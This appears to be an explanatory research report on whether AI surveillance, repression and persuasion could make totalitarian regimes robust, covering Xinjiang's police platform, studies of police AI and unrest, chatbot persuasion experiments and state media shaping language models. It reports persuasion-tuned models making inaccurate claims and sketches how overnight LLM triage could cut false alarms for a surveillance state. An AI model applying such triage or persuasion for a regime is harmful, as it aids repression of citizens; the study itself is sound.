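# AI surveillance, repression and persuasion, and the risk of robust totalitarianism

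## What Dafoe asked and what "robust totalitarianism" means

Governments have always watched, persuaded and coerced the people they rule, and for most of history all three took a lot of human labour. If artificial intelligence (AI) can do much of that labour, totalitarian governments might become stronger and harder to remove. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, called this danger "robust totalitarianism" and listed it first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The other three were war between great powers, AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, and a slow loss of values as competitors give up whatever puts them at a disadvantage.

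Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied large-scale risks. He drafted the research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. It contains about fifty pages of questions for a field that barely existed. Dafoe warned in the preface that attention to extreme risks does not necessarily mean they are likely.

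### What the agenda contains

In the introduction, Dafoe lists the means by which AI could bring about robust totalitarianism: lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, sensors in physical spaces, and digital footprints (the records people leave when they use phones and websites). He expects these to shift power from publics to elites, "especially leaders". The passage covers two dangers, that a democracy might slide into totalitarian rule and that a totalitarian government, once in place, might consolidate. On the second danger, he asks a little later whether AI-enabled surveillance, persuasion and robotics will make totalitarian systems "more capable and resilient".

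Dafoe gives a little detail in the part on domestic politics. He lists six things that help determine whether a government is liberal and democratic: who controls wealth, and the technology available for surveillance, repression, persuasion, advising individuals and organising groups. In about a paragraph on surveillance, he says it is plausible that ordinary use of digital systems (searches, emails, a phone's location, a face on camera) will soon yield enough information to reveal a person's behaviour, intentions, psychology and social circle. He suggests that this would first strengthen whoever can use the information, and so plausibly reinforce authoritarian governments.

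Dafoe discusses repression and persuasion together. A state with profiles of individuals and maps of their social networks could find and disrupt groups working against it. Autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of officers and soldiers, whose refusal has historically been one check on leaders. Dafoe ends by asking researchers to map these trends, study their consequences and propose safeguards. He offers no data on any of this and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He also says that questions about domestic politics matter less if human-level general AI arrives within ten years, presumably because slow political change would have little time to happen.

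He gives about as much space to the possible benefits. Some surveillance could make officials more accountable, and some could protect privacy. Dafoe's example is encryption that lets a computer search data for evidence of a crime without anyone seeing the data. AI advisors could help citizens take part in politics more easily, and coordination tools could help them find allies. For example, an American voter might promise to back a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate does the same, which is nearly impossible to arrange today.

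However, Dafoe guessed that good personal advisors would need something close to general AI and would therefore come late. The rulers' tools looked much nearer. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for a careers advice organisation, he said that the AI of the day, with more data, sensors and computing power, could already lead to universal surveillance. ChatGPT came out four years after his guess about advisors, and chatbots that will explain a ballot measure to anyone are now common, so the rulers' head start is probably smaller than it looked in 2018.

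Near the end of the agenda, Dafoe returns to safeguards and lists those that countries have used against "totalitarian capture": free elections, protected speech, independent courts, divided powers, and federalism. All of these work before the capture and offer little to people who already live under a totalitarian government.

In a later essay on the field's priorities, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) describes global robust totalitarianism as the limit of processes that include authoritarian surveillance and the displacement of workers, and suggests that such processes could lock in bad values permanently. His argument does not require a superintelligent machine, because it treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, repeats the list of dangerous tools but judges it too early to say whether AI will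 strengthen, weaken or transform the state. He notes that the printing press and public-key encryption both worked against central control.

### Authoritarian, totalitarian, robust

Brooker, in *Non-Democratic Regimes*, traces the word "totalitarian" to the Italian Fascists, who used it approvingly of their own state. In the 1950s political scientists adopted it to group communist and fascist governments together. Juan Linz then argued that many dictatorships did not fit this category. *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, by Linz and Stepan, distinguishes the type Linz called authoritarian from the totalitarian type by its pluralism, ideology, leadership and mobilisation. An authoritarian ruler tolerates some independent groups, has no elaborate ideology to impose, and does not usually require people to show their support in public.

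Linz treated authoritarian and totalitarian regimes as separate types. A looser usage, closer to Dafoe's, treats totalitarianism as a severe form of authoritarianism. In this usage, an authoritarian regime is a government that limits opposition and whose rulers voters cannot remove through free elections. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian one that also tries to control private life, belief and association. Some historians of Nazi Germany and of Stalin's Soviet Union argue that neither state came near total control and that both were chaotic inside. Their objection applies only to definitions that require a regime to achieve total control, and this one requires only that it try. AI might make a difference here, because better tools could narrow the gap between what such rulers want to control and what they manage to control.

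Dafoe never defines "robust", but in the 2022 chapter he writes of AI making totalitarianism *more* robust, which suggests that robustness is a matter of degree. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki defines robust totalitarianism as a kind that is especially good at enforcing its ideology and preventing internal and external threats. This definition leaves out what happens when the leader dies. A better working definition is totalitarian rule that can withstand the forces that ended earlier regimes. The extreme case is called "stable totalitarianism", which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes as a regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia.

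### Harsh, long-lived, impossible to dislodge

Discussions of robust totalitarianism tend to conflate three claims about a regime: that it is harsh, that it lasts for decades, and that nobody can dislodge it. A regime can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population, as 80,000 Hours notes, but ruled for only four years.

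Nazi Germany lasted twelve years, from January 1933 to May 1945. No German resistance movement came close to ending it, and the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 failed. Foreign armies destroyed it. The regime was fairly robust against its own population but not at all robust against the coalition it had provoked, which suggests that calling a regime robust means little without specifying the threat.

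The Soviet case raises the different problem of what counts as the same regime. The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, so communist rule lasted 74 years, or 69 counting from the union's formal founding in December 1922. (80,000 Hours gives 79, which fits neither count.) But Stalin died in 1953, and his successors ended the mass terror and emptied most of the labour camps. The state that fell in 1991 was still a dictatorship, but much less totalitarian. Citing the Soviet Union as proof that totalitarianism can last seven decades therefore means including about forty years in which the label fits badly.

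North Korea is the strongest counterexample to the view that such regimes always soften. The state was founded in September 1948 and has lasted 78 years, longer than the Soviet Union. Power passed from father to son in 1994 and from son to grandson in 2011, and neither handover brought liberalisation. The regime has survived almost entirely without AI, though Chinese troops saved it from defeat in 1950 and its nuclear weapons now deter invasion. Its survival is strong evidence of durability, but does not establish that nothing could dislodge the Kims.

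China's Communist Party has governed since October 1949. Scholars who use the term "totalitarian" generally apply it to China under Mao Zedong. After Mao died in 1976, his successors allowed private business, more travel and much more private life, and many specialists reclassified the country as authoritarian. Scholars disagree about whether Xi Jinping, leader since 2012, has made it totalitarian again. The dispute is partly about definitions. Brooker points out how hard it is to define authoritarianism so that it includes both military and one-party dictatorships but excludes totalitarian ones. The dispute matters here because China's surveillance systems supply much of the evidence on Dafoe's question. Findings from China bear most directly on whether technology helps an already durable party state, and conclusions about totalitarian rule require a further step.

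### What ended earlier regimes

80,000 Hours sorts the causes of past collapses under three heads.

It discusses outside rivals first. Totalitarian governments have often attacked their neighbours, and foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, imperial Japan, Fascist Italy and the Khmer Rouge.

The two forms of internal resistance are popular revolt, in which large numbers of ordinary people stop obeying, and elite defection, in which generals, ministers or party bosses abandon the ruler. The two often happen together. In Romania in December 1989, crowds turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he fell when the army stopped defending him.

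The succession problem is the tendency of harsh regimes to soften or split when the leader dies or leaves. The Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao both softened. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The Soviet Union dissolved within seven years.

These examples are illustrative, and the categories overlap. Mussolini lost office in July 1943 because his own Grand Council and the king turned on him, but Allied troops were already in Sicily. Gorbachev's reforms opened the way for the Soviet collapse, but it also required nationalist movements in the republics and soldiers who refused to storm the Russian parliament during the coup of August 1991. 80,000 Hours writes that such regimes have "inevitably" fallen to some mix of the three forces, which is too strong, since North Korea appears in the same passage and has not fallen. The list is still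 useful, because anyone who claims that AI will make totalitarianism robust should be able to explain how AI would counter each force.

### The argument in four premises

Dafoe asked questions without arguing for an answer, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Its first three premises come from his list of technologies, and the fourth comes from how 80,000 Hours connects such technologies to the causes of collapse.

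1. AI makes surveillance cheap and effective.
2. AI lets rulers shape what people believe.
3. AI lets rulers use force without human consent.
4. Together these defeat the three forces that ended earlier regimes.

If all four are true, a totalitarian regime with advanced AI would be robust in the sense defined above.

The surveillance premise bears mainly on internal resistance. People who want to overthrow a government have to find one another and agree on a plan, and a ruler who can see them doing it can arrest them early. This applies to generals as much as to students. Dafoe observes in the 2022 chapter that whether a coup succeeds often depends on when the incumbent learns of it. The premise requires surveillance to be effective as well as cheap, however, and a system that watches everyone at low cost but cannot tell opponents from people who merely complain is not effective.

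Persuasion would act earlier, by affecting whether people want to resist. It might also ease a succession, if the next generation of officials sincerely believes what the last one taught. The premise about force applies when surveillance and persuasion have both failed and crowds are protesting. A ruler in that position has always needed people willing to shoot. Machines that shoot on command would remove that need, and with it one of the main ways elites and soldiers have brought rulers down.

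All three claims hold only if rulers gain more than their opponents do, so Dafoe's counterweights belong in the argument. The EA Forum wiki also says that AI could destabilise totalitarian systems or help prevent them from emerging.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Dafoe's text supports least. Watching and persuading citizens doesn't stop a foreign army or keep a leader alive. 80,000 Hours fills both gaps with further assumptions that go well beyond face recognition and censorship. It assumes that foreign rivals are overcome because one state gets far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others by conquest or threat, or because a totalitarian faction captures a future world government. It also assumes that a dictator solves the problem of succession by handing the army, the surveillance system and the cyber weapons to an AI that keeps pursuing the same goals after the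 dictator's death, with error-correcting codes to prevent those goals from drifting.

The modest conclusion is that AI makes totalitarian and other authoritarian regimes harder to overthrow from within, so they last longer. Good evidence for the premises about surveillance, persuasion and force would largely establish this. The extreme conclusion, that a regime could become impossible for anyone to dislodge, also depends on the assumptions about world dominance and an AI successor. A person could therefore fully accept the modest conclusion and still think the extreme one far-fetched.

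## Surveillance: what AI lets a state see, and its errors

Watching people has always been expensive. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people to watch a country of 16 million, and relied on even more informers. The surveillance premise is that AI removes most of this cost while still identifying the ruler's opponents.

### From sensor to arrest

Several things have to happen before surveillance leads to an arrest. A camera, phone or checkpoint collects data. Somebody identifies the person the data describe and links the data to that person's other records, such as travel and family records. A person or a program flags people who look suspicious, and an officer goes to question them.

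AI has affected these steps very unevenly. Cameras and phones became cheap for reasons that have little to do with AI. AI made the largest difference to identification, because in the 2010s computer vision (software that interprets images) became good enough to match faces reliably, and police no longer needed someone to watch the footage. Joining the records is harder. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that recognising a face in the street is a different problem from acting on that information in time. Chinese cities also bought their systems from different firms (Weber 2025, *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*), so a police force often cannot exchange data with other services in its own city.

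### The Xinjiang platform

The best documented example of the whole process is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, used it during a campaign of mass detention against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims that began in late 2016. The most detailed account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, for which a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the phone app that connects officers to the platform.

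The platform collects data from face-recognition cameras, checkpoints, package deliveries and devices that log nearby phones. Officers add other details by hand, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car, and a national identity number links the records. The platform flags behaviour classed as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, more electricity than usual, or one of 51 suspect internet tools, which include WhatsApp. An officer receives an "investigative mission", visits the person or their relatives, and reports whether they seem suspicious.

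The flagging appears to have been quite crude. Much of it followed simple rules, such as that an officer should investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not examine the workings of the central system, which may have used more sophisticated methods. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems in different countries, also concludes that plain rules determined who was detained, even though advanced computer vision supplied much of the data.

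The platform also created an enormous amount of work for officials. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit people at home, and information from these visits went into the database. One official lamented that colleagues' eyes were tired and red from keeping up. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. In Xinjiang, easier data collection increased the work of follow-up, and the state was willing to assign people to do it.

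ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, obtained leaked police bulletins, one of which covers a single week in June 2017. That week the platform named 24,412 people as suspicious, of whom officials sent 15,683 to internment camps and formally arrested 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet detain 5,508. China's government called the documents fabricated, but specialists who examined them judged them genuine. Officials detained two thirds of the people on the list within days, although most of the flagged behaviour had no clear connection with terrorism.

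### What language models add

A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write and answer questions, could help with the steps that were still slow. It can read police reports, messages and location logs in different formats and summarise what they have in common. Many Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Ryan and colleagues cite a bureau in Weiyuan County that says its system analyses suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* lists report writing among the uses police are exploring.

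Chinese officers with Hikvision's newest cameras can now type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and get the matching clips, according to *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times investigation. The older network was good at finding people already on a watch list but poor at noticing anyone else. Authorities are now upgrading it to detect crowds as they form, starting with dense urban areas and areas around government and military buildings.

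Other uses involve guessing what people mean or plan. In The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*, a representative of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, says its software can infer when a caller is talking about a crime indirectly. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese surveillance company, that record research on using language models to interpret intercepted data, including location histories. Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly because firms have little commercial reason to improve them. The state is paying for models that can monitor those languages.

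Most of this evidence comes from purchasing records, police announcements and sales talk. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report on one study that drew on more than 300,000 procurement records from China's borderlands and Hong Kong. Such sources are good evidence of what police want, but much weaker evidence of whether the systems work. Ryan and colleagues judged in December 2025 that generative AI was still at an early stage in China's city surveillance networks, though the models have improved a great deal since. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026) describes a party that increasingly relies on AI for internal security but may be creating new vulnerabilities by doing so.

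People still do most of the follow-up. Weber writes that Chinese police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, and that officers still make the visits to dissidents. Software could take over some punishments, however. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first cities to use it. Weber imagines such a system barring everyone at a protest from public transport for two days, which would not require robots.

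### Police AI and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether police AI works. It studies facial recognition across China's prefectures, administrative areas that usually consist of a city and its surroundings. The study matches 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 to 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies. The protests, demands and threats come from a database that extracts events from news reports.

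Police buy more of this technology after unrest. When local unrest rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rise by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because places with more police AI also tend to have more unrest. A simple comparison between places would make the AI look useless or even harmful.

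Beraja and colleagues got round the problem with the weather. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help determine whether people elsewhere come out too, and no police force chooses its weather. A statistical procedure selected the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. The economists then asked whether the same protest-prone weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

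unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI) + controls

*b* is the effect of protest-prone weather in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and *c* is how much that effect changes with each extra standard deviation of police AI. The estimates are about 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. One extra standard deviation therefore removes about a quarter of the unrest that such weather would otherwise bring. An equivalent increase in AI and surveillance cameras together removes at least half. Cameras alone have no such effect.

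AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that richer or better-run prefectures simply have less trouble. But the estimate is fairly imprecise, and in the baseline version it is statistically significant only by a loose standard. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, and a prefecture that bought AI may have changed its policing in other ways, though controlling for police hiring and past unrest did not remove the effect. The estimate also covers only unrest triggered by the weather, which is much less than all unrest.

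The study also supports the claim about cost. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. The industry benefited too. Firms that won a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 48.6%, and were about three times as likely to begin exporting. Spending on repression therefore funds better tools for it, some of which are exported.

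Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability primarily to AI, at least so far. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown, so it would be wrong to infer from *AI-tocracy* that the Chinese public has gone quiet. The rise is still compatible with the findings in *AI-tocracy*, since unrest might have risen faster without the technology.

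### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but argue that it is far worse at searching a whole population for unidentified opponents. A system used for such a search estimates how risky each person is, and the regime has to choose a threshold for acting. A low threshold produces many false positives, or harmless people flagged as threats, while a high one misses real opponents. They call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

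The dilemma is severe because the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait being searched for, is tiny. Suppose that a million people include ten real threats, and that a test flags 99% of threats and clears 99% of everyone else. It will flag about ten real threats and about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Applied to all of China, the same test would flag about 14 million harmless people.

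This arithmetic depends on the test's accuracy, which can improve, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change it. A second check on the people the first one flagged also helps a great deal, if the two checks make independent mistakes.

| Test, applied to a million people with ten threats | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
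|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| One check, 99.9% accurate | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| One check, 99.99% accurate | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three independent checks, each 99% accurate | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Some trade-off remains unless accuracy is perfect, but it can become small enough for a government to ignore. Wrongly flagging a hundred harmless people per million would mean 140,000 people across China, which is a lot of injustice but a caseload its police could manage.

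The better reason for doubt is that the checks probably won't be independent. A second program trained on the same records as the first will also flag a student in Xinjiang who uses WhatsApp to talk to a cousin in Turkey. If the second check clears only half of the harmless people the first one flagged, 5,000 remain. A human reviewer may not be independent either, if clearing the wrong person could end the reviewer's career. Checking different evidence, such as a person's private messages, would help more than reviewing the same evidence again.

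The accuracy of these predictions is also hard to measure. Police who detain somebody before any offence never find out whether that person would have committed one, so they cannot correct their software as a bank can when it learns which transactions were fraudulent. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, and that local officials distort the data to please their superiors. Both problems would persist even with much better models.

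The argument that human checks create a bottleneck is true today, but it looks weaker if AI also does the follow-up. If each check takes an officer a full day, 10,000 false alarms occupy about 45 officers for a year. If a language model instead reviewed the messages and movements of everyone flagged overnight and passed on the hundred most worrying cases, one officer could visit them all in under six months. The other 9,900 or so people would never know they had been flagged, so they would have no new grievance. The Geedge research points in this direction, though there is little public evidence on how accurate such a system would be.

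The dilemma also depends on false positives hurting the regime, and in Xinjiang they seem to have done it little harm. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst quoted by ICIJ, argues that the apparent randomness was part of the method, because people who cannot tell what is forbidden live in fear. But the victims belonged to a minority in a country where nearly 92% of people are Han Chinese. A government that treated the majority this way would be taking a much bigger risk.

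### Zero covid as a test

The pandemic came close to testing this. China gave its citizens a green, yellow or red health code on their phones that determined whether they could travel or even leave home. Some people's codes turned red and they went into quarantine with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. This time the errors affected the majority too.

In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to protest about their deposits, and local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure because it revealed that officials could use the system for political convenience. It did damage trust, but as repression it was precise. The officials did not need to predict anything, since they were dealing with a known group of depositors.

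That November a fire in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed ten people, and many blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths. Thousands protested in several cities, holding blank sheets of paper. Weber describes the protests as probably the largest anti-government demonstrations since 1989. On 7 December Beijing lifted many restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of the calibration dilemma. They use the term "threshold whiplash" for the pattern in which a regime tightens control until people rebel and then loosens it abruptly.

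The example fits only loosely, because the protesters were angry mainly about lockdowns, which they would have hated even if every code had been correct. Economic strain also pushed Beijing to reopen, and the codes sorted people by infection risk rather than by dissent. The protests are better evidence on the narrower question of whether surveillance can stop a crowd from forming, and in 2022 it could not. It worked much better for tracing protesters afterwards. Ryan and colleagues report that police traced even those who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

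Something similar happened in 2024, when tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. Weber says the authorities could watch the rides for weeks, yet the scale still shocked them. Most of the riders were presumably not on any watchlist and had decided to go at short notice, so there was very little to detect in advance. Iran's street cameras did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026 either, which the government put down with gunfire. Surveillance of this kind is probably better at stopping a movement from lasting than at stopping a crowd from gathering, which still makes it very useful to a ruler who fears a coup or an organised opposition.

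### Silence, lies and encryption

Repression can also spoil the data that AI learns from, because frightened people stop writing what they think and the software gets fewer examples of dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Yang tested the idea with censorship data from China and found that AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Accuracy fell furthest in crises, when people began to reveal what they really thought and the regime most needed to know. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this, but data from freer countries helped. Today's language models learn from text from all over the world, so the problem may be smaller for them than for models trained only on what Chinese censors had left behind.

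A reliable lie detector, one of the technologies on Dafoe's list, would help a state learn what people try to hide. Nothing close to that seems to exist. In 2024 Alicia von Schenk and colleagues trained a language model on true and false statements about people's weekend plans, and it classified about 67% of them correctly. Most people do worse, but if the model were equally accurate on true and false statements, screening a million honest people would label about 330,000 of them liars. Some Chinese prisons already use software that is supposed to read emotions. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face-scanning roll call flags inmates who look angry, and a psychologist then intervenes. Looking angry is not evidence of lying and reveals little else about a person, but an inaccurate machine can still intimidate people who believe it works.

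The encrypted searches that Dafoe hoped would protect privacy work in principle, but they have met political objections. In 2021 Apple announced a related plan to check customers' photos against a list of known child-abuse images without learning about their other photos. It dropped the plan the next year, after security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list. An authoritarian government would write the list itself, so this kind of encryption offers its citizens little protection.

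### Use in democracies

Democracies use many of the same tools. Sania and colleagues describe Flock Safety, a private company whose licence-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Police have to log a reason for each search but often enter something too vague to audit, and informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state privacy laws. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, and officers have wide discretion because no specific law governs the technology. Amsterdam built an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and scrapped it after a series of audits.

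Moscow's metro, by comparison, introduced its face-recognition system, Sfera, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and they also arrested past protesters preemptively before public holidays. Sania and colleagues conclude that the features that help repression, such as merged databases and weak oversight, occur in democracies and autocracies alike. They left features that might restrain abuse for later work, so their study does not measure how much protection American or British courts and newspapers provide. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's.

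Carrozza and colleagues think AI surveillance may matter most in countries that are drifting towards authoritarian rule. China added its cameras to a network of neighbourhood committees, party officials and informers built up over decades. A government without such a network can now buy much of the technology ready-made, but it would still lack 200,000 people to knock on doors. Until AI can do more of that work, such a government will probably see far more than it can act on.

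## Persuasion: changing minds and controlling what people can learn

A ruler who cannot reliably find opponents might try to reduce their number through persuasion. The persuasion premise, that AI lets rulers shape what people believe, covers three powers. A government could use AI to argue with people one at a time. It could influence what AI systems tell their users. It could also block unwelcome information or bury it under other material. Researchers have measured one-to-one persuasion most thoroughly, but control over what people can find out is probably more useful to a dictator.

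### Arguing with people one at a time

The largest experiments come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* in *Science* in December 2025. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 factual claims the models made. In total, 42,357 people took part. The widely quoted figure of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once.

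Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved agreement about 9 points further than in a control group. Many people moved a little, so this does not mean that nine in a hundred changed sides. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

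The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive. Prompting, or changing a model's instructions, raised the effect by up to 27%. Post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from its main body of text, raised it by up to 51%. In the post-training method that worked, a second model scored a dozen or more possible replies at each turn and chose the most promising one to send. Average gains were smaller, amounting to a few points at most in absolute terms.

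| Change | Effect before (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Choosing replies with a second model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Choosing replies with a second model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Personalising the argument | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

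The small effect of personalisation matters for Dafoe's worry about states that hold detailed profiles of individuals, because it suggests that surveillance currently adds little to mass persuasion. In these experiments, models given a person's age, politics and reasons for holding a view were barely more persuasive than models given none of this information. A secret police file contains much more, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect.

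Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and accuracy suffered. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model and method shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The errors look like a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A propagandist would gain nothing obvious from adding lies, but would have little reason to correct the errors.

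*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Nature*, tested AI persuasion about candidates rather than policies. A model argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements usually do. However, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

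### Better than champions, if people keep reading

Human propagandists are persuasive too, so AI is best compared with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

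The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. An AI limited to human speed and length only tied with debaters who had received coaching. A state would therefore gain most from AI persuasion if citizens were willing to read the AI's long replies.

Changing opinions is also different from getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. A ruling party or a protest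 movement could use this equally well to mobilise its supporters.

There is still little evidence on AI persuasion outside surveys. In the debater study's final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, though again in text conversations that the researchers had arranged. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on research that put the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, although traditional methods still scaled better.

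None of these experiments asked people living under a dictatorship about their own government. Such people might discount what a state chatbot tells them. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with two scholars of Chinese censorship, Truex recalls unpublished research on readers of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Truex's impression is that they know the paper is propaganda and correct for it. But people under a dictatorship would also be less likely to hear a rebuttal, so persuasion might last longer than it did in Britain.

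### State media inside the models

A government can also influence a chatbot that it neither owns nor regulates, because models learn from text on the web and governments publish a great deal of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of this influence, five of them about China.

The researchers began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other sites.

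Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. Given the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

In the third study, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, on extra Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China was a democracy and not an autocracy. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable,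 but less so.

In the fourth study, researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time when the question was not about China. The fifth study found a similar pattern with questions from real users. The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

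Only the Llama experiment shows that state media causes more favourable answers, and only for one fairly small model, though a repeat with Llama 3.1 supports the result. The comparisons between Chinese and English show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese may simply think better of China, and the effect of ordinary web text on Llama suggests that this is part of the explanation. The 37-country result is a correlation. Most of these measurements record which of two answers is more favourable but not by how much, so a figure of 75% could reflect many small differences.

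When the team repeated some of the studies on current models, every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was very strongly correlated with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and such answers). The newer models also completed many more of the state-media phrases, though larger models memorise more text in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both languages.

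### China's rules for chatbots
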